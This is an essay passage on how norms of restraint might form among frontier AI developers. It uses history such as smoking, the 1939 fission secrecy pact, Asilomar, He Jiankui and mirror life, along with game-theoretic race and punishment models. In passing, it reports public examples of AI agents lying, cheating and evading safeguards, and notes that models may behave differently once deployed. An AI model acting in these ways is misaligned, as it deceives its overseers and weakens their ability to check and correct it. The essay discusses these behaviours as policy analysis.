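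Even with the widest range, the students bought some chips, mostly cheap ones, though in theory purely self-interested players would have bought none. Under uncertainty, developers may therefore be willing to take cheap precautions, such as publishing test results, but avoid expensive ones, such as delaying a release.

### Smoking

Smoking is the best-documented case of slow harm that people overlooked. Lung cancer usually appears decades after someone starts to smoke, and most smokers never get it, so their own experience gave smokers little reason to suspect cigarettes. Smoking was also too common to stand out. In 1950, Richard Doll and Austin Bradford Hill compared 649 men who had lung cancer with 649 men in hospital for other reasons, mostly in London. Only 2 of the cancer patients were non-smokers, compared with 27 of the others. The difference was important, but about 96 per cent of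 the men without lung cancer smoked too, so a doctor who saw only his own patients would have had trouble noticing it.

An American study published the same year found a similar pattern, but neither study changed behaviour much. In 1954 American tobacco companies disputed the evidence in advertisements in hundreds of newspapers. Apart from a brief dip, cigarette consumption per adult in the United States kept rising until 1963. In January 1964 a report by the US Surgeon General concluded that smoking caused lung cancer in men. Congress then required warnings on packets and later banned cigarette advertising on television and radio. About a third of American adults still smoked in 1980, down from 42 per cent in 1965.

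These measures mostly treated smoking as a risk that smokers chose for themselves. A norm against smoking near other people needed evidence that the smoke harmed them too. In 1981 Takeshi Hirayama published a study that had followed more than 91,000 non-smoking Japanese wives for 14 years. Those whose husbands smoked heavily were about twice as likely to die of lung cancer as those whose husbands didn't smoke. In 1986 the Surgeon General concluded that other people's smoke could cause lung cancer in healthy non-smokers. Over the next two decades, bans spread to aircraft, offices, restaurants and bars.

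This norm had begun to form before evidence of harm to bystanders strengthened it. Minnesota restricted smoking in many public places in 1975, after campaigns by non-smokers who already objected to the smoke. With the evidence, someone who asked a smoker to put out a cigarette was objecting to a harm rather than expressing a preference about smells or interfering in a private choice. In Bicchieri's terms, smokers now had good reason to think that others believed they ought to stop, and might do something about it if they didn't.

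The Surgeon General's report on smoking came 14 years after the first strong studies, and a later Surgeon General's conclusion that secondhand smoke harms bystanders took another 22. Millions of smokers died in that time, but their deaths did not make it harder for anyone else to quit, so society could still correct itself late. A norm against releasing untested AI models might similarly depend on showing that such models harm people who never chose to use them, but there may be less time to collect the evidence.

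### Waiting for scientific agreement

Scientists often suspect a danger long before they can prove it. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, compares science to a court in a 2026 post on the blog Planned Obsolescence. Courts exclude rumours and first impressions even when these would point to the right verdict. The Swedish scientist Svante Arrhenius estimated in 1896 how much carbon dioxide from human activity would warm the planet, but by Cotra's reckoning, scientists took roughly another 80 years to reach anything like a consensus.

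She doesn't want to abandon these standards. They let people with different starting beliefs agree, which the sceptic and the worried colleague could not do after 30 clean releases. She thinks governments that relied less on science would be more likely to ban vaccines than to write sensible rules for AI. She also sympathises with an essay from the blog then called AI Snake Oil, which argued that estimates of existential risk from AI are too unreliable to guide policy. But she thinks insisting on such high standards for AI could get people killed, because the technology changes faster than researchers can study it.

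A METR experiment found that AI tools from early 2025 made some software developers slightly slower. When METR tried to repeat the experiment with tools from late 2025, developers dropped out or changed what they worked on because they did not want to risk having to do their usual tasks without AI. The first result was out of date within a year, and the method that produced it no longer worked.

Nielsen argues that a sufficiently convincing warning about an extreme risk would probably lead people to prevent the disaster. Sceptics could then say that the danger had never been real. Campaigners against smoking didn't have this problem, because people who kept smoking provided evidence that the warnings were right.

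Cotra still thinks researchers could reach a consensus strong enough to justify serious technical standards in time. They no longer have to speculate about whether people will connect AI agents to the internet or let them work unsupervised, and they have thousands of public examples of agents lying, cheating and evading safeguards. New models also appear so often that researchers can quickly see whose predictions were right. This is a fair reply to the comparison with Arrhenius, who couldn't expect to see his forecast tested. But it applies best to what AI agents do on a particular task, which researchers can observe in an afternoon, much sooner than they could tell whether a society is losing the ability to govern itself.

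### What could stand in for visible harm

People don't have to wait for serious harm if they can learn enough from smaller failures. Barkett and colleagues recommend a system like the one American aviation uses, in which pilots and others report mistakes anonymously and without blame, and analysts look for patterns. They would add an independent investigator modelled on the US National Transportation Safety Board, which publishes its findings in full. This would help with structural secrecy, because a worried engineer could report a problem without going through the managers who want to release the model.

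A rise in reported incidents could mean that models have become more dangerous, that more people are using them, or that staff have become more willing to report. Analysts would need to know how much people used each model as well as how often it failed. Near misses can also make people bolder, so an incident report should explain what prevented the harm and whether that protection would work next time.

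Capability tests can give an even earlier warning. A developer can check whether a model can break into a computer network before anyone uses it to do so. But Barkett and colleagues note that models have often done well on standard tests while behaving in worrying ways that the tests were not designed to detect. Passing a test can therefore also give false reassurance. Barkett and colleagues recommend requiring separate evidence of safety for each new generation of models, whatever happened with earlier ones, and making the people who can halt a release independent of those who want to ship it. Tests of single models will also miss harm that builds up across many models and companies. To track the loss of human influence, governments would need other measures, such as the share of their revenue that comes from taxing people's work.

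How researchers present such measures affects how serious a change seems. In *Binary climate data heightens perceived impact of climate change* (2025), Liu, Snell and colleagues told 799 people about a fictional town with cold winters and a lake where people skated. Some saw a graph of the town's average winter temperature from 1939 to 2019, and others saw a graph of whether the lake had frozen each year. The researchers made the trends in the two graphs equally strong. On a scale of 1 to 10, people who saw the lake graph rated the impact of climate change at 7.5 on average, while those who saw the temperature graph rated it at 6.6.

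A second experiment suggested why. The researchers had built a gradual trend into both kinds of graph, but 73 per cent of people who saw the lake graph thought there had been a sudden change, compared with 56 per cent of those who saw the temperature graph. People can attribute a small shift in temperature to ordinary variation, but they are more likely to think that something has changed when a lake that used to freeze stops freezing. The effect also appeared with real temperature and lake records.

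AI researchers could use the same approach by reporting whether a model can complete a particular dangerous task without help, instead of giving it a score out of 100. A government could report whether taxes on work still cover most of its spending. But the apparent jump in the lake graph is an illusion, and critics could fairly object if researchers relied on it to alarm people. An either-or display can also hide a change, because a model that gets closer to passing a test each year is still recorded as failing until it passes.

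Either-or tests might help developers coordinate, as well as help persuade the public. Since nobody knows where the real danger line is, developers could agree on an artificial one, such as a test result that obliges them to stop. They would then know exactly what the others expected of them. However, players in Barrett and Dannenberg's game automatically lost €15 if they missed a known line, whereas a developer who crosses an artificial line loses nothing unless someone imposes a penalty. Barrett and Dannenberg make a similar point about the climate, and recommend enforcement like the trade restrictions in the Montreal Protocol.

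### Whether slow risks leave time to correct course

One reply is that a slow disaster gives people more chances to stop it than a sudden one. The 2026 essay *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* takes this view of AI 2027, a scenario in which a series of increasingly capable systems leads to catastrophe. According to the essay, the scenario is more realistic than a sudden leap in capability but less likely than it once seemed, and people on that path would probably see some warning signs. The mathematician John von Neumann made a more general case in a 1955 essay that Nielsen quotes. He thought the only safeguard against dangerous technology was "a long sequence of small, correct decisions", and he noted that humanity had come through similar tests before.

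Hurlstone, White and Newell, in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals, and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, tested whether a group can recover if a warning arrives partway through. Groups of six played for ten rounds, and each player started with $40. If the group's total contributions fell below a danger line, everyone lost 90 per cent of the money they had left. Some groups knew that the line was $120. The rest knew only that it was somewhere between $0 and $240, but after five rounds some of them unexpectedly received better information:

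| What players knew about the danger line | Average contribution per group | Average chance of avoiding disaster |
|---|---|---|
| $120 from the start | $119 | 90% |
| $0 to $240 throughout | $101 | 42% |
| Narrowed to $84–$156 halfway | $109 | 38% |
| Narrowed to $108–$132 halfway | $124 | 61% |

Groups that received the more precise warning gave significantly more in the second half than groups that received no warning, so five rounds of uncertainty had not ruined their ability to cooperate. Their chance of avoiding disaster also improved, but with only ten groups of each kind, that could have been luck. A contribution of $22 per player would have removed the danger completely, but only two of the ten groups with the more precise warning gave that much. The vaguer warning made no significant difference.

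Early warnings about AI are likely to resemble the vaguer warning. Players in the game also kept the same power to respond throughout, unlike people who are gradually losing influence to AI. Time helps more with other slow risks. If AI models gave slightly worse medical advice each year, doctors, courts and journalists could expose the problem and force companies to fix it even after a long delay.

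## Norms agreed before any disaster

Scientists have several times agreed to hold back their work because of a harm nobody had yet seen, much as some American shoppers gave up aerosols years before the ozone hole appeared. When such agreements work, a norm can start forming before the danger does. The best-known cases come from physics and biology, and their results were more mixed than their reputation suggests.

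### Secrecy about nuclear fission

The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard began to worry about nuclear explosives before anyone knew how to make one. He had realised that if a nucleus struck by one neutron released two, the reaction could sustain itself. In 1935 he proposed that physicists share results in this area only with colleagues in England, America and perhaps one or two other countries. Weart's *Scientists with a secret* reports that leading British physicists thought secrecy was alien to science and his chain reaction was unworkable, which was true of the versions he then had in mind. Szilard had expected this response, and complained that many people would think action premature until it was too late.

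Szilard was living in New York when news arrived in January 1939 that uranium nuclei could split. On 2 February he warned Frédéric Joliot, who led the French research, that physicists might need to stop publishing. Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, answered the same suggestion with "Nuts!", but in March he agreed to accept his colleagues' majority view. Under their plan, physicists would still submit papers to journals, so that the submission date protected their claim to a discovery, but the journals would delay printing. Laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts privately. Two prominent British physicists promised support, and Niels Bohr went along despite his doubts.

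Joliot refused in early April to join the secrecy pact. The American government's official history, *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, attributes this to a single letter that had already appeared in print. Weart found that Joliot's team also disliked secrecy on principle and needed discoveries to raise money for nuclear power. Nor could they believe that everyone would keep to a pact that, as far as they knew, only two refugees on the fringes of the Columbia group were promoting. A letter from Fermi or Bohr might have been more convincing. The agreement failed even though only two groups in the world, in Paris and New York, were making the crucial measurement at the time. On 22 April the French published their estimate of how many neutrons each fission releases, and scientists in Britain and Germany moved to alert their governments.

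Szilard went back to persuading people one at a time. In 1940 he withheld his own reactor calculations, and a senior colleague at Columbia asked Fermi to keep quiet about a measurement showing that carbon would work in a reactor. German scientists later got that measurement wrong, abandoned carbon and tried to use a rare form of hydrogen, which they never had enough of.

On 15 June 1940, two physicists at Berkeley published the first step towards making plutonium, because they hadn't seen the connection between their work and fission. Physicists as far away as Britain protested. Nobody punished the pair, but the outcry strengthened the position of Gregory Breit, a physicist at Wisconsin who had begun asking journal editors to send him papers on fission before printing them. Within weeks his committee controlled all American publication on the subject. The *Physical Review* received a paper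 on plutonium in January 1941 and printed it only after the war (APS News, 2024).

Physicists therefore took five years to adopt self-censorship after Szilard's first appeal, or about 17 months after his letter to Joliot. They did so before anyone had seen a nuclear explosion, but foresight was not the only reason. German troops were overrunning France, and the Berkeley physicist Ernest Lawrence told Breit that he would have opposed the plan six months earlier. Stopping publication also gave information away. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American papers on fission had stopped appearing, guessed the reason and wrote to Stalin.

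### Recombinant DNA

Recombinant DNA combines genes from different species. In the early 1970s Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned experiments with DNA from a virus that causes tumours in animals. A colleague, Robert Pollack, worried that the tumour genes might get into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Berg could not be sure his staff were safe, so he paused the work. In 1973 other researchers gave *E. coli* a gene for antibiotic resistance, and scientists at a conference that summer asked the US National Academy of Sciences to look into the dangers.

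The result was a one-page letter in *Science* in July 1974, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, by Berg, Baltimore and colleagues. It asked scientists everywhere to postpone the most worrying experiments until an international conference had assessed them. The signatories included Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen, who had run the antibiotic experiment and had more to gain than almost anyone from continuing. Many scientists objected, but everyone complied, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*.

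About 150 scientists, several lawyers and 16 journalists met for four days at Asilomar, California, in February 1975. The scientists decided, though not unanimously, that research should resume under strict rules. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, issued guidelines in the summer of 1976. The pause had begun about a year after the first collective warning, and the detailed rules came two years after the pause began.

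The guidelines matched each type of experiment to a level of containment. Physical containment ran from P1, which was ordinary good practice, to P4, which required airlocks and a shower on the way out. Biological containment ran from EK1, a laboratory strain of *E. coli* that rarely colonises the gut, to EK3, a weakened strain whose safety had been confirmed in animal tests. At the middle level, EK2, no more than about one bacterium in 100 million should survive outside the laboratory, so a spill of ten billion would leave no more than about 100 alive. These levels replaced a question of degree with a short list of categories that any laboratory could check.

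NIH could enforce the rules because it paid for most of the research. In 1977 a team in San Francisco cloned the rat insulin gene using a piece of DNA that NIH had not yet certified. They destroyed the clones and repeated the work with approved material, and a Senate subcommittee later questioned them about it. In 1980 Martin Cline of the University of California, Los Angeles, tried recombinant DNA on two patients abroad without his university's approval. He lost research grants and his position as head of his division.

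Within a few years, experience showed that the dangers were small, and NIH relaxed the guidelines. According to the magazine Distillations, when Berg was asked in 1977 whether he would do it again, he said he didn't know, although he thought it had been right at the time. The episode is good evidence that a norm can form before any harm occurs, but because the danger turned out to be slight, it isn't evidence that such a norm would stop a catastrophe.

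Critics also object to how the scientists went about it. Senator Edward Kennedy complained in 1975 that scientists alone had imposed and lifted the pause, so they were making public policy in private. *Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (1975), the organisers' statement, gives the purpose as reviewing scientific progress and discussing how to deal with potential biohazards. The organisers set aside biological weapons and the genetic modification of people. Commercial interests also went largely unexamined, although Stanford had applied for a patent on the basic technique in November 1974, during the pause, and Boyer later co-founded the biotechnology company Genentech.

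The critics have a point, but the narrow agenda probably made agreement possible. A meeting that also had to settle the ethics of altering human beings would hardly have finished in four days. But involving the public need not have taken long. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted some of this research at Harvard and MIT and appointed a panel of residents, most of them without scientific training, to study it. Within about seven months the city had passed an ordinance that let the work continue with extra safeguards. Cambridge later became a centre of the biotechnology industry.

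### Heritable genome editing

One of the questions Asilomar left out was whether to alter genes that people pass on to their children. It became urgent once the gene-editing tool CRISPR made precise changes cheap. In early 2015 a group that included Berg and Jennifer Doudna, one of CRISPR's inventors, urged scientists not to attempt such changes in patients. That December an international summit in Washington, with the Chinese and British academies among its hosts, declared that going ahead would be irresponsible until researchers had resolved the safety questions and society broadly agreed that the use was appropriate. This statement came less than a year after the group's appeal, and as far as anyone knows, scientists followed the norm for almost three years.

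Breaking the norm against implanting edited embryos required only embryos, standard laboratory equipment and a cooperative fertility clinic. In November 2018, just before a second summit on genome editing, held in Hong Kong, the biophysicist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genomes he had edited to make them resistant to HIV. More than 100 Chinese scientists condemned the experiment almost immediately, and his university dismissed him. In December 2019 a court in Shenzhen sentenced him to three years in prison and fined him 3 million yuan. China later made implanting edited embryos a specific crime. When the Russian biologist Denis Rebrikov proposed a similar experiment in 2019, Russia's health ministry called it premature, and there is no sign that he went ahead.

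The breach therefore led to a stronger norm, as visible harm often does, but only after the children had been born. Several American scientists had known about the plan, and some privately advised He Jiankui against it, but none made it public. He also seems to have seen himself as a responsible pioneer, since that same week he published ethical principles for such work in an article that the journal later retracted. The summit had said when editing might become acceptable, which left each scientist to judge whether that time had come.

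This is a general weakness of norms that one person can defeat. In 2016 the philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg named it the unilateralist's curse. Suppose *n* people can each perform a harmful act, and each has a probability *e* of wrongly concluding that it is worthwhile. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least one of them goes ahead is

1 − (1 − *e*)ⁿ.

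If each person independently has a 5 per cent chance of error, the chance that at least one of them errs is 26 per cent for six people and over 99 per cent for a hundred. Even if they all mean well, the most optimistic person decides the outcome.

### Mirror life

Many of the molecules in living things could exist in two forms that mirror each other, like a pair of hands, but life mostly uses only one. Its proteins are made of left-handed amino acids, and its DNA contains right-handed sugars. A mirror organism would use the opposite forms. Drug developers like mirror molecules because the body's enzymes can't easily break them down. For similar reasons, a mirror bacterium might evade immune systems, as well as the viruses and predators that limit the numbers of ordinary bacteria.

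Scientists first warned about mirror life in 1992, with little effect. *Danger in the mirror* (Ireland, 2026) reports that as late as 2019, the US National Science Foundation awarded $4 million to a team that hoped to build mirror cells and deploy them safely. The turning point came in December 2024, when *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe, Belkaid and colleagues, 2024) called for a halt to research aimed at creating mirror bacteria unless new evidence showed that the danger was not extraordinary. Some of its 38 authors had been trying to build a mirror cell themselves. In *Mirror Bacteria Research Poses Significant Risks, Dozens of Scientists Warn*, Adamala and Glass describe themselves as passionate defenders of scientific freedom who rarely call for bans. Adamala told Zadeh, in *The Doomsday Organism*, that scientists usually act only after something happens, which in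 this case would be too late.

By April 2025, 96 experts from more than 20 countries had endorsed a call for measures to prevent mirror life. Several American funders ruled out paying for it, and UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a global moratorium. On 20 July 2026, the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) barred federal funding for creating mirror organisms. Federally funded researchers who fail to recognise and report prohibited work can lose their funding and become ineligible for more for up to five years. All this took 19 months, with very little pressure from the public, who, according to Zadeh, barely noticed the warning.

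Nobody has tested the norm yet, because nobody is known to be trying to build a mirror bacterium. After an international meeting in Singapore in September 2026, The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it* noted that there was still no binding global ban and that many funding rules did not cover privately funded work. Supporters of restraint mostly see voluntary commitments as a first step. Carnegie Endowment (2025) hopes that pledges by scientists and funders will lead to stronger government action.

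Scientists also disagree about where to draw the line. Many regard a mirror ribosome, a reversed version of the structure that makes proteins in cells, as the key milestone. Some want to prohibit it, while others think it would be useful for manufacturing drugs. Sebastian Oehm, one of the scientists behind the 2024 warning, argues in BBC Science Focus' *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* that the line should be well short of disaster, because otherwise a slight overstep would put the world at risk. The biochemist David Perrin doubts that the danger is so great. He points out that short mirror proteins have provoked strong immune responses in some animal studies and that several common antibiotics should still work. At a workshop described in the National Academies' *Mirror Image Biology* (2026), one participant thought it was too early even to choose measures for reducing the risk.

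The 2024 warning put mirror life at least a decade away, but the technology is advancing. In 2026 researchers at the University of Minnesota assembled a synthetic cell from non-living chemicals that could copy its genome, grow and divide for a few generations. The cell isn't mirror life, but Internazionale's *Meglio non passare attraverso lo specchio* (2026) lists it among the advances that could bring mirror life sooner than expected.

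Kalra, Crawford and colleagues (2026), in *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, argue that prevention has to come before the first organism exists, since it may be impossible to contain. They want the United States to promise never to make one, even if it suspects another country of doing so. In Bicchieri's terms, this would be a conviction. Governments would give up little by making this promise, because a mirror bacterium has almost no use. Anyone who believes the warning would be worse off building one, whatever their rivals did. The norm therefore depends more on people believing the science than on their trusting each other, and the most likely violators are people who reject the warning or think they could control the organism as a weapon.

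### What made early restraint possible

| | Who could break the norm | Forbidden act | Cost of waiting | Who could punish a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission | A few laboratories | Publishing results on fission | Credit for discoveries and, for the French, money for nuclear power | Colleagues and, from 1940, journal editors |
| Recombinant DNA | Laboratories with the new technique | Experiments on a published list | Seven months' delay, then the cost of containment | NIH, through its grants |
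| Heritable editing | A scientist with access to a fertility clinic | Starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo | Low, since screening embryos can prevent most inherited diseases | Employers, journals and courts |
| Mirror life | Nobody yet | Creating a mirror cell that can reproduce | Very low | Public and private funders |
| Frontier AI | About six companies, and more as costs fall | Not agreed | Customers, revenue and perhaps the lead | Customers, staff, investors and governments |

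The four scientific cases are famous partly because somebody managed to organise restraint, so they are weak evidence of how often such attempts succeed, but the differences between them are useful. The 1939 fission pact involved a small group and restricted an act that was easy to recognise, but it failed because the French had too much to lose and too little reason to trust the others. Whether a norm holds depends on how much the most tempted person would give up by complying, which can be much more than the average. Nearly all geneticists gave up very little by waiting to edit embryos, but He Jiankui expected fame for being first.

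Berg and Adamala were also very credible when they asked for restraint, because they were giving something up. Berg had stopped his own experiments before asking others to stop theirs, and Adamala had abandoned a goal she had worked towards. Szilard was just as sincere, but in 1939 he had no job and little standing, which is partly why Joliot ignored him.

### Whether frontier AI meets these conditions

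The companies that train the most capable AI models are few enough to know one another well, as the physicists did, but most of the other conditions are missing. A biologist who waited seven months to run an experiment could expect to keep her salary and laboratory, whereas an AI company that waits that long may lose customers for good. Its investors also put in their money expecting it not to wait.

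Szilard understood that scientists who withhold results need compensation. Besides protecting their credit for being first, he suggested extra pay for young physicists who gave up publications that would have made their names. Credit and a small salary supplement might also satisfy a researcher at an AI company, who could register a result now and publish it later. They would not replace the revenue the company loses by delaying a model, although OpenAI did accept some delay when it released GPT-2 in stages in 2019.

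No institution has the power over AI companies that NIH had over molecular biologists. The companies pay for their own research and can announce results without a journal. Even in biology, formal control has been weakest over privately funded research. The NIH guidelines did not bind companies, though most chose to follow them, and the American ban on funding mirror organisms leaves private funding to future legislation. The closest equivalents to NIH for AI may be large customers and the suppliers of computing power, who could refuse to deal with a company that breaks a norm. But unlike NIH, which earned nothing from risky experiments, they also profit from AI.

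The hardest condition to meet is a clearly defined forbidden act. Implanting an edited embryo is a distinct act, whereas a model's capability and the thoroughness of its testing are matters of degree. The Asilomar guidelines offer a partial solution. They dealt with a range of risks by assigning experiments to levels, and developers could similarly agree that a model with a given capability requires a given kind of security. Levels are harder to assign to models, however, because a model may behave differently once people start using it, while researchers can measure how well a bacterium survives outside a laboratory.

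These cases are also a poor guide to slow-building risks. A single laboratory could create a mirror bacterium or a gene-edited child in one project, so everyone knew what to prevent. No single project causes the loss of human influence that Kulveit and colleagues describe. Early norms therefore look more achievable for specific steps that speed up that loss, such as letting AI systems design and train their successors without human review.

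Even then, developers would have to choose the step before taking it. Oehm complains that biologists are crossing some of the possible lines on the way to mirror life before anyone has discussed whether those lines matter. The same has happened in AI. A few years ago, developers could have agreed that people should write the code for training new models. By Amodei's account, AI now writes most of the code at major AI companies, and developers never discussed such an agreement.

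## What keeps a norm in place among competitors

Even if AI developers had agreed that people should write the code for training new models, each of them could have gained by quietly letting AI write it. A rule that costs money survives only if companies expect to lose more by breaking it than they would save. Somebody therefore has to notice breaches and penalize them, and every competitor would rather leave this to someone else.

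### How quickly rivals have to notice

Two self-interested companies that play a prisoner's dilemma only once have nothing to deter them from cheating. If they play it every few months, each can threaten to stop cooperating with a rival that cheats. A company earns *T* in a round when it cheats and its rival cooperates, *R* when both cooperate, and *P* when both cheat, where *T* > *R* > *P*. Its discount factor, *d*, measures how much it cares about the future. If *d* is 0.9, a dollar in the next round is worth 90 cents now.

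Suppose the rival holds back until it discovers that the company has cheated, and cheats from then on. If discovery takes *L* rounds, the cheat earns *T* for *L* rounds and *P* in every round after that. Holding back is at least as profitable when

*d*ᴸ ≥ (*T* − *R*)/(*T* − *P*).

If *T* = 5, *R* = 3 and *P* = 1, the right-hand side is one half. With a discount factor of 0.9, *d*ᴸ is 0.53 after six rounds and 0.48 after seven. A company that always holds back earns the equivalent of 30 today, while one that cheats earns 28.7 if its rival finds out after six rounds and 30.9 if its rival finds out after seven. The norm therefore holds only if cheating is detected within six rounds.

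That margin can vanish if companies believe that one lead will decide the competition. Recursive self-improvement gives them a reason to believe this, since a developer whose models build better models might pull so far ahead that nothing its rivals did later would matter. A company has a lower *d* if it thinks the contest could end in any round, and a higher *T* if it thinks a head start is very valuable.

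| What the company believes | *d* | *T* | Longest delay that still deters cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| The competition will continue indefinitely | 0.9 | 5 | 6 rounds |
| Each round has a 20% chance of being the last | 0.72 | 5 | 2 rounds |
| A head start is worth more | 0.9 | 13 | 1 round |
| A head start is worth far more | 0.9 | 25 | None |

Once *T* is above 21, even catching every cheat after one round isn't enough. The belief has this effect even if it is false.

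How quickly rivals notice cheating also determines how long their retaliation has to last. They can cheat in return for a limited time and then go back to cooperating. With the figures in the first row, two rounds of retaliation are enough if they notice after one round, but they need five if noticing takes three rounds and 21 if it takes six. Since retaliation here means releasing untested models too, a long punishment could do far more damage than the original offence. Developers would be better off with mild sanctions aimed at the company responsible, but those work only if someone is watching closely.

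### Models of an AI race

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modeled the extreme case in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), where the first team to build a powerful AI wins everything. Each team has a level of skill and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest skill minus safety finishes first, and its AI avoids disaster with probability *s*. Teams also differ in enmity, *e*, which ranges from 0 for a team that doesn't mind who wins to 1 for a team that thinks a rival's victory is as bad as a disaster.

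Suppose two teams know each other's skill and one leads by an amount Δ. If the leader chooses a safety level *s*, which is its chance of avoiding disaster, the trailing team can still win by choosing a level just below *s* − Δ. Winning that way is worth about *s* − Δ to the trailing team, while letting the leader win is worth *s*(1 − *e*), where *e* is the enmity between the teams. The trailing team will therefore let the leader win only if *s* is no more than Δ/*e*, and the leader can't be more careful than that without being overtaken. With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.4, and the chance of disaster is 60 per cent. With the same lead, an enmity of 1 raises the chance to 80 per cent, and an enmity of 0.2 or less removes the danger.

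Armstrong and his co-authors found that extra teams can increase the danger and, to their surprise, that information about the teams' capabilities can too. Two teams that know they are almost level will both cut their precautions to almost nothing. In the repeated game the problem was secrecy, but rivals there need to know only whether a company has kept to the rule. An inspector could tell them that without revealing how capable the company's next model is.

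*To Regulate or Not* (Han, Pereira, Santos and Lenaerts, 2020) models a race in which companies earn money along the way and risk a setback that wipes out their gains. If skipping precautions makes a company *v* times as fast, and the race is short with a very large prize, carelessness tends to spread whenever the chance of a setback is below 1 − 1/(3*v*). Yet the companies would do better as a group if they were all careful whenever that chance is above 1 − 1/*v*. If skipping precautions makes a company 1.5 times as fast, then between a 33 and a 78 per cent chance of a setback, careless companies tend to drive out careful ones even though this leaves the group worse off.

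When the risk is below 33 per cent, the model implies that forcing every company to be careful would be a mistake from the companies' point of view. The basic version leaves out harm to anyone else, and the public would want precautions at much lower levels of risk. In a longer race, careful companies can sometimes prevail without outside help. Nobody knows the values of *e* or *v*, so these percentages are not forecasts. The models are more useful for identifying what makes restraint fragile, above all a short race between companies that are nearly level.

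### Who does the punishing

When there are more than two competitors, each can leave it to the others to punish a norm violation. A developer that publicly accuses a rival may lose a partner or invite scrutiny of its own record, while its other rivals benefit from the accusation without taking those risks.

The political scientist Robert Axelrod simulated this problem in *An Evolutionary Approach to Norms* (1986). Each group had 20 players with two traits. Boldness was the risk of discovery a player would accept, and vengefulness was the chance that it would punish a cheater it saw. A player who cheated gained 3 points, and every other player lost 1. Each time a cheater was punished, the cheater lost 9 points and the punisher lost 2. Players with high scores had more offspring, which inherited their traits with occasional mutations.

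If each of the 19 others sees the cheating with probability *S* and punishes it with probability *V*, the cheat expects to lose 19 × 9 × *SV*, or 171*SV*, and gains from cheating overall when *SV* is below about 0.018. In a group of six, like the leading AI developers, the expected loss is only 45*SV*, so cheating is worthwhile when *SV* is below about 0.067. Each member of the smaller group therefore has to be almost four times as likely to see and punish cheating in order to deter it.

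In Axelrod's simulation, players who readily punish cheating at first drive out those who readily cheat. After that, each punishment loses the punisher points and gains them nothing, so punishing becomes rarer until cheating is worthwhile again. In one of his five runs, cheating had taken over by the end. He then added a metanorm, under which players also punish anyone who sees cheating and lets it pass, and the norm held in all five new runs. However, when Galán and Izquierdo rebuilt the model in *Appearances Can Be Deceiving* (2005), they could get the opposite results by running it for longer or slightly changing its settings. The metanorm is a plausible way to keep people punishing cheating, but the simulation is weak evidence that it lasts.

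In *Governing the Commons* (1990), Elinor Ostrom, who later won the Nobel prize in economics, describes villages that managed shared pastures, forests and irrigation canals for generations without ruining them. The people who monitored use in these villages were users themselves or answered to the users. In Törbel, in the Swiss Alps, a rule from 1517 forbade villagers to send more cows to the summer pasture than they could feed over the winter, and the official who fined offenders kept half of each fine. On some Spanish canals, a farmer finishing his turn at the water met the farmer waiting for the next one, so each could watch the other without extra effort.

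Penalties in these communities usually started small and grew if the offender persisted. A small fine could work because most people were willing to comply as long as they believed others did too, and the fine showed them that somebody was paying attention. Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomás reviewed 91 later studies in 2010 and found good support for most of Ostrom's conclusions.

AI developers could copy the graduated penalties. A company that failed to publish a promised test result might first get a public notice, then lose access to shared research, and finally lose customers. The villagers had two advantages that are harder to reproduce. They could count each other's cows, and they expected their grandchildren to use the same pasture, so they valued future benefits almost as much as present ones (a discount factor close to 1).

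### Two industries after a disaster

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. By the end of that year the companies that ran American reactors had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect one another. Another accident at any plant could turn the public against all of them, a position that Joseph Rees's study of INPO describes in its title, *Hostages of Each Other* (1994). The companies also had little to lose by being careful, because most were regional monopolies that didn't compete for customers.

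Every year or two, INPO sends a team that includes staff from other plants to inspect and grade each plant. The grades are confidential, but chief executives hear them at a private meeting in front of their peers, and the industry's insurer considers them when setting premiums. INPO also relies on the government's Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which can shut a plant. At Peach Bottom, also in Pennsylvania, INPO criticised the managers for years with little effect. The commission closed the plant in 1987 after learning that operators were sleeping on duty. INPO then pressured the company's leaders, and the top executives left.

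Emergency shutdowns at US nuclear plants fell from about seven a year per reactor in 1980 to about one in the early 1990s. Government regulation was also tightening, so we can't credit the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) with the whole decline. INPO also missed problems. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that acid had eaten almost through the lid of the reactor vessel.

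After gas from a Union Carbide plant killed thousands of people in Bhopal, India, in 1984, the main American chemical trade association adopted a programme called Responsible Care and made it a condition of membership. Companies promised to follow codes on pollution, transport and emergency planning. In the programme's early years, no outsider checked whether they did, and the association expelled nobody for breaking the codes.

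*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) compared toxic emissions from members' and non-members' plants between 1987 and 1996. Members did not improve faster than other companies, and some results suggested they improved more slowly. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013) compared members' plants with similar plants outside the programme and estimated that membership raised toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16 per cent. A company could apparently gain the reputation of membership without doing the work. The association later began to require outside certification.

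| | Nuclear operators | Chemical companies | Frontier AI developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can a careless company take a careful one's customers? | Hardly | Yes | Yes |
| Could one company's disaster close the others? | Yes | Less likely | Perhaps |
| Who inspects? | Peers and INPO staff | At first, nobody | Evaluators whom some companies have invited |
| What happens after a bad report? | Embarrassment, higher premiums, possible closure by the regulator | At first, nothing | Mostly bad publicity |

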